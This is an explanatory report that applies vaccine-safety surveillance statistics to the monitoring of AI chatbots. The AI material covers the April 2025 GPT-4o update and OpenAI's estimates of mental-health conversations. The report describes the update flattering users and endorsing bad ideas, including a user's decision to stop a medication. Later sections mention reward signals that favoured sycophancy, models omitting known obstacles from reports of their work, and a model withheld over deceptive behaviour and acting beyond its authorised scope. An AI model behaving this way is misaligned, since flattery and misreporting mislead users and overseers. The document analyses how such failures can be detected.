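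Publicity can change the ratio in either direction. If news about bowel obstruction doubles the reports of it for the new vaccine, a rises to 24 and the PRR to 11.3, even though no more infants are ill. If the news instead leads parents to report twice as many fevers and sore legs, b rises to 376 and the PRR falls to 3.1. After CDC's announcement about RotaShield, the national immunisation hotline saw a sharp rise in calls about rotavirus. By the end of 1999, VAERS had 112 reports of intussusception that began before mid-August, compared with 15 reports in early July. Many of the later reports probably described illnesses that started before the announcement.

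Some of the extra reports reflected a real increase in cases. Zanardi, Haber and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine*, confirmed 98 cases, of which 60 had begun within a week of vaccination, compared with 7 to 16 expected by chance. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) used a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many cases VAERS had still missed, comparing VAERS reports with cases from the two follow-up studies. If an independent search finds 100 cases and 50 of them also appear in VAERS, then VAERS probably contains about half of all cases. CDC estimated that VAERS had received reports of about 50% of the cases after RotaShield.

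Disproportionality analysis can miss a problem that all the products share. If nearly every vaccine causes soreness at the injection site, for example, no vaccine stands out for it. This limitation matters more for AI than for vaccines because products built on the same model share its faults. If an update made them all fail in the same way, complaints about that failure could rise in every product while every proportional reporting ratio (PRR) stayed near 1.

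### Weekly counts in the Vaccine Safety Datalink

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which CDC set up in 1990 with several large healthcare organisations, has the missing denominator. Its electronic records show who received a vaccine and who later needed medical care, so researchers can use them for active surveillance. Each week, they compare the total number of cases of a chosen illness since monitoring began with a baseline taken from past rates or from people who received a different vaccine.

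Repeated weekly checks, like Taipei's daily ones, produce false alarms by chance. The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) to keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period at a fixed level, usually 5%.

The test compares two explanations of the data. If nothing has changed, the number of cases follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, with the expected number E as its average. If the true rate is r times the baseline, the average is rE. For an observed count O, the ratio of the two probabilities is

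rᴼ × e^(E − rE)

Nobody knows r in advance, so the test uses the value that makes the ratio largest, which is O/E. Taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = (E − O) + O × ln(O/E)

The test applies this formula only when O is greater than E. Otherwise the LLR is zero, because the aim is to detect an increase.

Suppose a provider expects 4 safeguard failures for a user group over the weeks monitored so far and finds 11. Then

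LLR = (4 − 11) + 11 × ln(11/4) ≈ −7 + 11.1 ≈ 4.1

The researchers raise an alarm when the LLR reaches a critical value, which depends on how long they plan to continue. In a table that Kulldorff and colleagues published in 2011, the critical value is 3.47 for a 5% error rate and a plan that ends once 10 cases are expected. The group's LLR of 4.1 is therefore a signal. Ten failures would have given an LLR of about 3.2, which is too low. If the provider had planned to test only once, at the end of those weeks, nine failures would have been enough. Checking every week can delay the alarm by up to two failures.

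The result also depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline should have been 6 failures instead of 4, the LLR for 11 failures is only 1.7. A provider with two months of data for a small group could easily make an error of that size. The test also assumes that the count of failures is correct, so a provider that counts with an imperfect classifier has to correct for the classifier's mistakes.

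### A signal in one age group

The Datalink produced a signal in only one age group after the FDA licensed the MMRV vaccine in 2005. MMRV combines the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine with the chickenpox (varicella) vaccine, so a child needs one injection instead of two. Weekly monitoring of children aged 12 to 23 months found more than the expected number of febrile seizures (convulsions caused by fever). In February 2008, CDC's advisory committee stopped preferring the combined vaccine to separate injections.

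A fuller analysis led by Nicola Klein, published in 2010, found that toddlers who received MMRV were about twice as likely to have a febrile seizure 7 to 10 days later as toddlers who received the two vaccines separately on the same day. That was about one extra seizure per 2,300 doses. Datalink researchers later studied children aged 4 to 6, who usually receive the second dose, and found no increase. An average across both ages would have understated the risk for a one-year-old and overstated it for a five-year-old. Because the increase did not appear in the older children, the case does not show how much earlier a signal can appear in one group than in another.

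Which days the researchers counted also mattered. If the risk of a seizure doubles for four days and they count seizures over six weeks, the total rises by only about 10%. A safeguard failure that happens only late in very long conversations could be just as hard to see in an average over all conversations.

### False alarms from many groups

The MMRV researchers knew from the start which age group and which illness to monitor. A provider may not know which group a failure will affect, so it may want to monitor many. Suppose it tests 50 user groups every week for a year, each time with a 5% chance of a false alarm:

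50 × 52 × 0.05 = 130

A monitoring team should expect 130 false alarms in a year even if every safeguard works exactly as before. If five real failures occurred that year and the tests found them all, the positive predictive value, or the share of alarms that are real, would be about 4%.

A simple remedy is to use a stricter threshold. *Automated, Laboratory-based System Using the Internet for Disease Outbreak Detection, the Netherlands* (Widdowson, Bosman and colleagues, 2003) describes a system that compares laboratory counts for about 40 diagnoses with counts from the same season in the previous five years. For most diagnoses, it signals when a count is more than 2.56 standard deviations above the expected number, which happens by chance about 0.5% of the time. For the 50 user groups, that threshold would reduce the expected false alarms from 130 to 13.

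The Dutch system also ignores a rise if there are fewer than three cases in seven days or five in four weeks. This removes many signals from isolated cases of rare infections, but Widdowson and colleagues acknowledge that it lowers sensitivity. For a few dangerous infections, such as hantavirus, a single case still triggers a signal. Staff meet every week to decide which signals deserve action, and Widdowson and colleagues warn that too many signals could overwhelm the staff and hide the real ones.

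The Bonferroni correction is stricter still. It divides the error rate by the number of tests, which limits the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5%. With 2,600 tests, each has to meet a threshold of about 0.002%. For a group with 100 expected failures a week, the alarm then goes off at about 145 failures instead of 118.

The higher threshold delays detection when the problem is modest. If an update raises the group's average to 120 failures a week, the uncorrected test has about a 60% chance of detecting the increase in any given week, so the average wait is less than two weeks. With the correction, the chance falls to between 1% and 2%, and the average wait is more than a year. The delay is much shorter for a severe problem. If the average rises to 150, the corrected test has about a two-thirds chance of detecting the increase in the first week.

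A cumulative test such as MaxSPRT is less affected by this problem, because a small excess accumulates from week to week. With 100 failures expected and 120 observed each week, the LLR grows by about 1.9 a week. After three weeks it reaches 5.6, which exceeds the critical values of a little over 4 that Kulldorff and colleagues give for their longest plans. With one such test per group, the provider would expect 2.5 false alarms a year from 50 groups, instead of 130. The Dutch system gets some of the same benefit by checking four-week totals as well as seven-day totals. In tests on *Salmonella* data, the longer period added 10% more signals, from outbreaks that grew too slowly to exceed the seven-day threshold.

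Some corrections tolerate a few false alarms as long as most alarms are real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The provider calculates a p-value for each group, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing has changed, and ranks the groups from the smallest p-value to the largest. For 50 groups and a 5% false discovery rate, it finds the largest rank k for which the p-value is at most

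k/50 × 5%

and flags that group and all those ranked above it. If only one group is affected, its p-value generally has to be 0.1% or less, as under a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests. If five groups are affected, a p-value of 0.5% can be enough for all of them. The procedure therefore works best when a failure reaches several groups at once. *Autoimmune Reporting Signals in FAERS Reports Listing COVID-19 Vaccines as Suspect Products*, a disproportionality study, applies it separately to sets of tests that the researchers defined in advance, such as 14 tests by age. Used once a week, it does not allow for the repeated weeks, which require a different method.

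A provider can also limit false alarms by monitoring fewer groups closely. It can choose in advance ten groups where it has reason to expect problems, test them every week, and search the remaining 40 less often. It will then detect problems sooner in those ten groups, but take longer to detect unexpected problems in the others.

### Monitoring medical AI with few labels

Some hospitals use AI to read scans or predict which patients will become seriously ill. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose monitoring these tools with formal hypothesis tests. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Where hospitals do check, clinicians often review average performance by hand and at irregular intervals.

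Dolin and colleagues would first test whether the data have changed since before release. The patients may be different, for example because a hospital starts to admit older people. A disease may become more or less common. Or the same symptoms may come to mean something else, as when a new variant of a virus makes people ill in a different way. If the data have changed, the next test is whether the tool has become worse. Let M₀ be its performance before release, M₁ its performance now and τ the largest drop that the hospital is willing to accept. The test raises an alarm only if there is strong evidence that

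M₀ − M₁ > τ

If τ is 5 percentage points, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87% would not justify an alarm, however many patients the hospital had checked. Vaccine researchers instead test for any increase over the baseline, so with enough data they can detect differences too small to matter.

Dolin and colleagues also propose a test that compares the pattern of correct and incorrect predictions across types of patient before and after release. It can detect that errors have shifted from patients under 40 to patients over 70 even if the total number of errors has not changed. To find the affected group, they suggest searching groups above a minimum size for the one whose performance dropped most. Because this search compares many groups, some will look worse by chance. For hospitals that run many monitors at once, Dolin and colleagues recommend corrections that continue to control false discoveries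 as new tests are added.

All the performance tests need labels, the true answers used to check the tool's predictions. In medicine, labels can take months to arrive or require a specialist's time. In AI safety, a label might be a trained reviewer's judgement that a chatbot should have offered a crisis line. Suppose a safeguard's failure rate for one group rises from 1% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase in a single comparison at the 5% significance level, a provider needs about 600 labelled conversations from before the change and 600 from after it. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 groups, it needs about 1,500 from each period. If reviewers label 100 of the group's conversations a week, the correction delays detection from 6 weeks to 15.

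Dolin and colleagues suggest two ways to manage with fewer labels. In active labelling, an algorithm selects the cases whose labels are likely to be most informative, and they cite methods that do this without raising the false alarm rate. A hospital can also use a substitute label that arrives sooner, such as whether a patient returns within 30 days instead of 90. They acknowledge that these substitutes can be inaccurate or become less reliable over time. Their position paper reports no hospital trial of the whole approach, so it does not show how many labels a hospital would save or how much sooner it would detect a problem.

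The paper also deliberately excludes generative models such as chatbots, for which several of its assumptions would fail. For example, its tests assume that the cases within each period are independent, but messages from one conversation are not, and neither are hundreds of attempts to use the same jailbreak. Ten failures from one persistent user are much weaker evidence of a general problem than ten failures from ten users, but the tests would give them the same weight.

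The tests for changes in the data also assume that only one thing has changed. For example, the test for a change in the patients assumes that the relationship between symptoms and diagnosis has stayed the same. Dolin and colleagues say this assumption is usually impossible to verify without further tests. When a chatbot launches in a new country, the users, their languages and the meaning of what they write can all change in the same week.

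The product can change too. Infants who received RotaShield in December and in June received the same vaccine, so CDC could add their cases together, but a chatbot's developer may replace the model every few weeks. If the provider restarts its count with each new version, it loses the evidence collected so far. For a group with 4 expected failures a month whose true rate has doubled, the LLR takes about nine weeks on average to reach 3.47, so a provider that restarts every six weeks will often miss the problem. If the provider carries the count over, a faulty new version can go undetected because months of good results from the old one offset its failures. A provider can run both counts, but this requires more tests and produces more false alarms.

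Labeling rules also change. If a company decides in May that its chatbot should offer a crisis line after milder signs of distress, a conversation that would have passed review in April may count as a failure in June. The measured failure rate then rises even if the chatbot behaves as before. To distinguish a change in the rules from a change in the chatbot, the company can keep a sample of the April conversations, if its privacy policy allows it to keep them that long, and ask reviewers to relabel them under the new rule.

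## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down can stand in for a trained reviewer's label, and it is cheaper and arrives within seconds. In April 2025 OpenAI gave these ratings a larger role in training an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated chatbot flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. This is called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. It can be dangerous, as when one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

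### How the update passed OpenAI's checks

The fullest account of the launch is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later. OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, which favours answers that score highly on several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

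An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are

frank answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering answer: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

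The frank answer scores higher when w is 0.4 (0.72 to 0.66), but the flattering answer scores higher when w is 0.6 (0.74 to 0.68). OpenAI has not published the real weights.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from the person who asked the question. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer.

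Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experts also spent time talking to the model. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the old one. None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

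Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the A/B test liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company had concluded the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

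| Signal | What it measured | When OpenAI had it | Result | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Before launch | Generally good | Counted in favour of launch |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Before launch | Users liked the new version | The main reason for launching |
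| Expert testers | Their own impressions from using the model | Before launch | Some found it slightly off | Overruled |
| Public complaints | Users' objections to the flattery | From the first days after release | Strongly negative | Part of the user feedback that preceded the rollback; exact weight unknown |

Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning.

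OpenAI recognised the problem about three days after the rollout began, but there had been earlier signs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received an influx of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The version that OpenAI restored in April dated from late March, and Altman described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Comparing the April version with its predecessor would therefore have understated the problem.

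### Dilution and mismeasurement

An average rating can hide harm in two ways. One is dilution, in which a large group's small gains outweigh a small group's large losses. If an update makes 98% of users better off by 1 point and the other 2% worse off by 20, the average still rises:

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58

With gains and losses of this size, the average would rise as long as fewer than 1 in 21 users were harmed. Splitting the figures by group can reveal harm that the average hides, as with the filter that failed for teenagers.

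The other is mismeasurement, in which the rating is wrong. Suppose the harmed 2% lose 20 points but enjoy the praise so much that they rate the change at +5. The average rating is then 1.08, while the true average is 0.58. Splitting the ratings by group is even more misleading, because the harmed users rate the update higher than everyone else does. To find the harm, the provider needs some other measure, such as an independent reviewer's judgement of the conversations.

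Later research suggests that mismeasurement is common with flattering chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations that a classifier had flagged for their potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their view of reality. Among rated conversations, the flagged ones received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the overall baseline. This is close to direct evidence that ratings can be higher for more harmful conversations, although the classifier measured only potential for harm and most people probably never rate a conversation.

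*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

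Counting messages may not help either. In the user studies behind *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated a chatbot designed to be objective 3.66 for respect on average, and the most sycophantic one 4.47. Yet they exchanged about as many messages with the objective chatbot (3.57 on average) as with the sycophantic one (3.28).

Some users also grew attached to GPT-4o over a longer period. When OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. One man credited the model with talking him out of a suicide attempt. High user approval does not establish whether a model is harmful.

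OpenAI's account mostly supports mismeasurement. The people in the A/B test liked the model, and OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Dilution may also have occurred, but neither of OpenAI's statements breaks the ratings down by user group. They also omit the size of the A/B test, the ratings themselves and the number of experts who objected.

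OpenAI does not say which users were affected first or how many were harmed. It did not start searching conversations for signs of distress and counting them until later that year. The only clue about a particular group of users is OpenAI's finding that memory made sycophancy worse "in some cases", though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

Complaints can give an early signal that a model is sycophantic, but they do not show whom it is harming, because someone who believes the praise has no reason to complain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe those who objected to the update as OpenAI's "most vocal users". One of them tested ChatGPT by mockingly asking about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and recognised the flattery at once when it replied that the idea had potential.

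### What OpenAI has done since

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It said it would treat behaviour problems, including those involving personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

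Within months, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy test scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5, where lower is better. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to produce answers that score well. The card also reports that in early A/B tests in real use, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying users. These figures come from a random sample of answers, so they do not depend on which users chose to rate answers. But OpenAI gives only the relative reductions, so 69% could mean a drop from 10% of answers to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%.

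Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* mentions a study by researchers in New York and London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. OpenAI has also tested for emotional reliance, a related behaviour, with a set of evaluations introduced in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* in October 2025.

OpenAI has reported less on sycophancy more recently. The chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have no section headed sycophancy, though tests under other headings may cover some of it. On 29 October 2026, the company updated the model behind free ChatGPT to make it briefer and less flattering. Infobae reports that the announcement gave no comparative results on flattery, so readers cannot check whether the update reduced it. The announcement did disclose that the new version made more factual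 errors than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that its score on the company's mental health benchmark fell from 51.73 to 48.68.

OpenAI now announces small changes in tone, but its *Model Release Notes* entries for two such updates in March 2026 list only improvements, not the limitations it had promised to explain.

The company now also uses feedback to find cases for evaluators to examine. Its factuality test draws on real conversations in which users flagged errors, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). This should work well for mistakes that users notice, such as a wrong date, but much less well for flattery that they enjoy.

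The clearest change in OpenAI's launch decisions came in September 2026, when the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work. OpenAI had promised to block launches over behaviour, and it did so here. But the decision did not rest on experts' impressions alone, because the model had performed poorly on internal tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI also had more than experts' impressions to go on in June 2025, when it withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

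OpenAI now also requires alignment evaluations before its staff can use Astra models internally, and it forecasts misbehaviour by replaying past coding tasks with a new model. It does not block a release for every regression. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol despite finding that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, a finding the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

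### How much weight a few experts should have

In April 2025, the expert testers were the only ones to warn of a problem before launch. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers overruling them the biggest mistake of the episode. Delaying the update would also have done little harm, since users already had a working version of GPT-4o and OpenAI expected the update to be subtle.

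Lambert explains why the company launched the update anyway. It had perhaps hundreds of measurements, most of them favourable, and AI researchers are used to trusting numbers. He adds that models often feel strange in ways that are hard to define, so a developer that held back every odd one might release very little.

The episode became well known because the testers were right. To decide how much weight to give testers' objections, OpenAI would also need to count how often they objected to a model that turned out to be fine. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would object to 4 faulty updates and 19 sound ones, so only 17% of their objections would be correct (the positive predictive value). If each objection blocked a launch, OpenAI would hold back 19 sound updates, some of which might fix other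 failures, to stop 4 faulty ones.

An objection can instead trigger a short investigation. The testers might write down what bothers them, such as excessive praise, and the company could collect answers to 200 prompts from both the old and new versions. Reviewers who did not write the prompts would pick the more flattering answer in each pair without knowing which version wrote it. If the versions were equally flattering, the reviewers would pick the new one about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 would be strong evidence that the new version is more flattering. The investigation would delay the launch by only a few days.

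This depends on a tester noticing something. Lambert suspects that many people at leading AI companies overlook how average users experience a model, because they write unusually skilful prompts or use different versions. A team that tests mainly in short English conversations is unlikely to notice flattery that appears only in Portuguese or only after a hundred messages.

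## Counting rare mental health conversations in ChatGPT

A provider can also look for harm by counting real conversations that show signs of trouble, without waiting for a tester to notice it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (a state of extreme energy and overconfidence), and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

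Conversation logs can contain warning signs that nobody else has seen. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who wrote to ChatGPT about her distress for months and died by suicide in February 2025. According to her mother, the woman's therapist did not know she was suicidal. But signs this serious appear in so few messages that a small error in detection can change the count severalfold.

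### How OpenAI made its estimates

OpenAI began with detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what a sensitive conversation looks like and how the model should and should not respond. The mental health guide covers psychosis and mania, and less severe signs such as an isolated delusion. The guide to emotional reliance separates healthy use from an exclusive attachment to the chatbot that harms someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

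The company then used a detection system to flag conversations in real ChatGPT traffic. It estimated how often the signs appear and how much less often the updated model's replies broke the guides. Because real cases are rare, it also ran offline tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each problem, with another model grading the replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies from newer and older models.

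| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users per week with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in non-compliant replies, real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Compliant replies in hard tests, August and October models | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

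The two suicide figures use different definitions. The figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The three problems also overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. A weekly estimate does not show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total for signs of psychosis or mania could range from 560,000, if the same people showed them every week, to 29 million, if different people did each week.

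### Distress and safeguard failure

The prevalence of distress measures how many users are in trouble, whatever the chatbot does. The failure rate measures how often the chatbot responds badly to them. The number of bad replies depends on both:

bad replies = messages × share showing distress × share of those that get a bad reply

Suppose ChatGPT receives a billion messages, 0.01% show signs of psychosis or mania, and 2% of those get a bad reply. That makes 2,000 bad replies. The total would rise to 4,000 if twice as many messages showed these signs, or if the safeguard failed twice as often, but only the second change would mean the safeguard had become worse. A high share of such messages also does not show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, since people who are already ill use it too.

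The reductions of 65 to 80% are relative to the earlier failures, so the remaining failures may be a small share of all replies. If 5% of replies fell short in August, an 80% reduction would leave 1% in October. heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the update, misreads the reduction as a failure rate when it concludes that more than 20% of responses still fall short of what OpenAI wants. OpenAI published only the relative change for real traffic, as it had for sycophancy.

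The hard tests cannot supply the missing rate. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use, because it chose conversations in which its existing models did badly. This choice also favours newer models, because a new model that fails as often as the old one, but in different conversations, would score higher.

Scores can also change when the model does not. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the August model scored 50.7% on emotional reliance. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) listed the same model at 68.8%. With 1,000 conversations, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, so OpenAI had probably changed the test or its grading.

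The clinicians' ratings provide a partial check, but they show smaller improvements than OpenAI measured in real traffic. The gap is surprising because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older and apparently worse model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) had already reported that GPT-5 reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o.

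Disagreement among the clinicians may explain part of this difference. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable in only 71 to 77% of cases. If each reply has a correct rating and the clinicians err independently, and equally often on good and bad replies, agreement of about 74% means that each is wrong about 15% of the time. At that error rate, if the true share of bad replies fell by 65%, from 40% to 14%, the clinicians would report a fall of only 42%, from 43% to 25%. The difference could also arise because they rated unusually hard conversations, or because they object to some replies that OpenAI's guides allow.

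### Why a good detector is usually wrong

The prevalence estimates face a different difficulty. Suppose a detector has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and 0.01% of messages are true cases. In a million messages there are 100 true cases, and it finds 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 messages, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Its positive predictive value is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

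So about 99 of every 100 flags are wrong. For half of the flags to be right, specificity would have to be about 99.99%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it does not publish its system's sensitivity or specificity.

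False alarms are easier to accept when the response is a helpline number than when it is an alert to a teenager's parents. A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If reviewers with the same 99% sensitivity and specificity read all 10,098 flagged messages, and their mistakes are independent of the detector's, they would confirm 98 true cases and about 100 false ones, so only about half of the confirmed cases would be real.

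If the provider knows how often its detector errs, it can estimate the true prevalence without checking each flag. The share of messages flagged, F, consists of true cases that the detector finds and non-cases that it wrongly flags. With P for true prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity,

F = P × Se + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp)

Solving this for P gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

P = (F + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

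In the example, F is 1.0098%, and the formula gives the right answer:

P = (0.010098 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0001, or 0.01%

But the result depends on knowing specificity almost perfectly. Suppose the detector's real specificity is 99% and the provider uses a slightly different figure:

| Specificity the provider assumes | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 98.99% | slightly below zero |
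| 99.00% | 0.01% |
| 99.01% | 0.02% |
| 99.10% | 0.11% |

Overstating specificity by 0.1 percentage points makes the estimate eleven times too high. To measure a specificity of 99% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the provider would need about 3.8 million correctly labelled messages from people who are not in distress. Even then, its estimate could be anywhere from about zero to 0.02%.

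Errors in sensitivity distort the estimate much less than errors in specificity. If the detector finds 80% of cases but the provider assumes it finds 99%, an estimate that should be 0.01% comes out at 0.008%. When a condition is rare, nearly all messages are non-cases, so a tiny increase in the share of them wrongly flagged adds more flags than all the true cases together.

This also makes trends hard to interpret. If the prevalence in the example doubled, flags per million messages would rise from 10,098 to 10,196, or about 1%. If an update to the detector lowered its specificity from 99% to 98.9%, flags would rise by about 10% even if prevalence stayed the same. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods develop and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

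Counting users instead of messages gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. Suppose its specificity is 99.99% and a healthy user sends 50 messages a week. The chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

That is seven times OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania. A provider can reduce these errors by judging whole conversations or by requiring several signs before it counts someone. OpenAI does not say how it derived its user estimates from messages, or whether it used the Rogan–Gladen correction or any other.

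### Counting within a small group

OpenAI's post does not break down the estimates by age, language or country, so they cannot show whether one group showed signs of trouble before the others. Such a breakdown would be difficult to produce even if reviewers made no mistakes. A random sample of a million messages contains about 100 with signs of psychosis or mania. A group that accounts for 1% of traffic supplies 10,000 of the messages and about one of the 100 cases, with a 37% chance that it supplies none.

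Safeguard failures are even rarer. If the model responds badly to 5% of these cases, the provider would have to sample about 20 million messages from all users to expect one failure in that group.

One remedy is stratified sampling, in which the provider divides messages into groups, called strata, and decides how many to sample from each. To find 100 true cases among speakers of a language that makes up 1% of traffic, the provider would need to sample about 100 million messages at random from all users, or about a million if it sampled only from those speakers. Even a million messages are far too many for people to read.

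The provider can save much more by also dividing the group's messages into flagged and unflagged ones and oversampling the flagged ones. Suppose the group sends 10 million messages a month, including 1,000 true cases, and the detector has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Reviewers have time to read 2,000 messages. If they chose them at random, they would expect to find 0.2 cases. Instead, they read 1,500 flagged messages and 500 unflagged ones:

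| | Messages | True cases | Reviewed | Cases reviewers expect to find | Messages each reviewed one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,899 | 900 | 1,500 | 124 | 7.3 |
| Unflagged | 9,989,101 | 100 | 500 | 0.005 | about 20,000 |

The reviewers must then reweight their results, because flagged messages are greatly overrepresented among the ones they read. They count each reviewed message the number of times shown in the last column. The 124 cases therefore represent about 900 in the whole group, which is the right number for the flagged messages. Without the weights, the reviewers might conclude that 6% of the group's messages show psychosis or mania, when the true figure is 0.01%.

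The unflagged messages remain a problem. The reviewers will almost certainly find no cases among the 500, but that does not mean the detector missed none. The rule of three gives an upper limit. If the true share is p, the chance of finding no cases in n independent messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a value of p close to 3/n, so with 95% confidence the share is below

3 / 500 = 0.6%

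Among 10 million messages, a limit of 0.6% allows for up to 60,000 missed cases, while the detector actually missed 100. To lower the limit to 1,000, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 unflagged messages and find no cases. If they found one case in the sample of 500, its weight would add 20,000 to the estimate.

If the detector gives each message a score, the provider can divide the messages better by adding a third stratum for those that scored just below the threshold. If this stratum contained 20,000 messages and 80 of the 100 missed cases, 500 reviews would find two on average, and each would count as 40. These reviews would not find the other 20 missed cases. Psychiatric records might reveal some of those, because the records do not depend on the detector.

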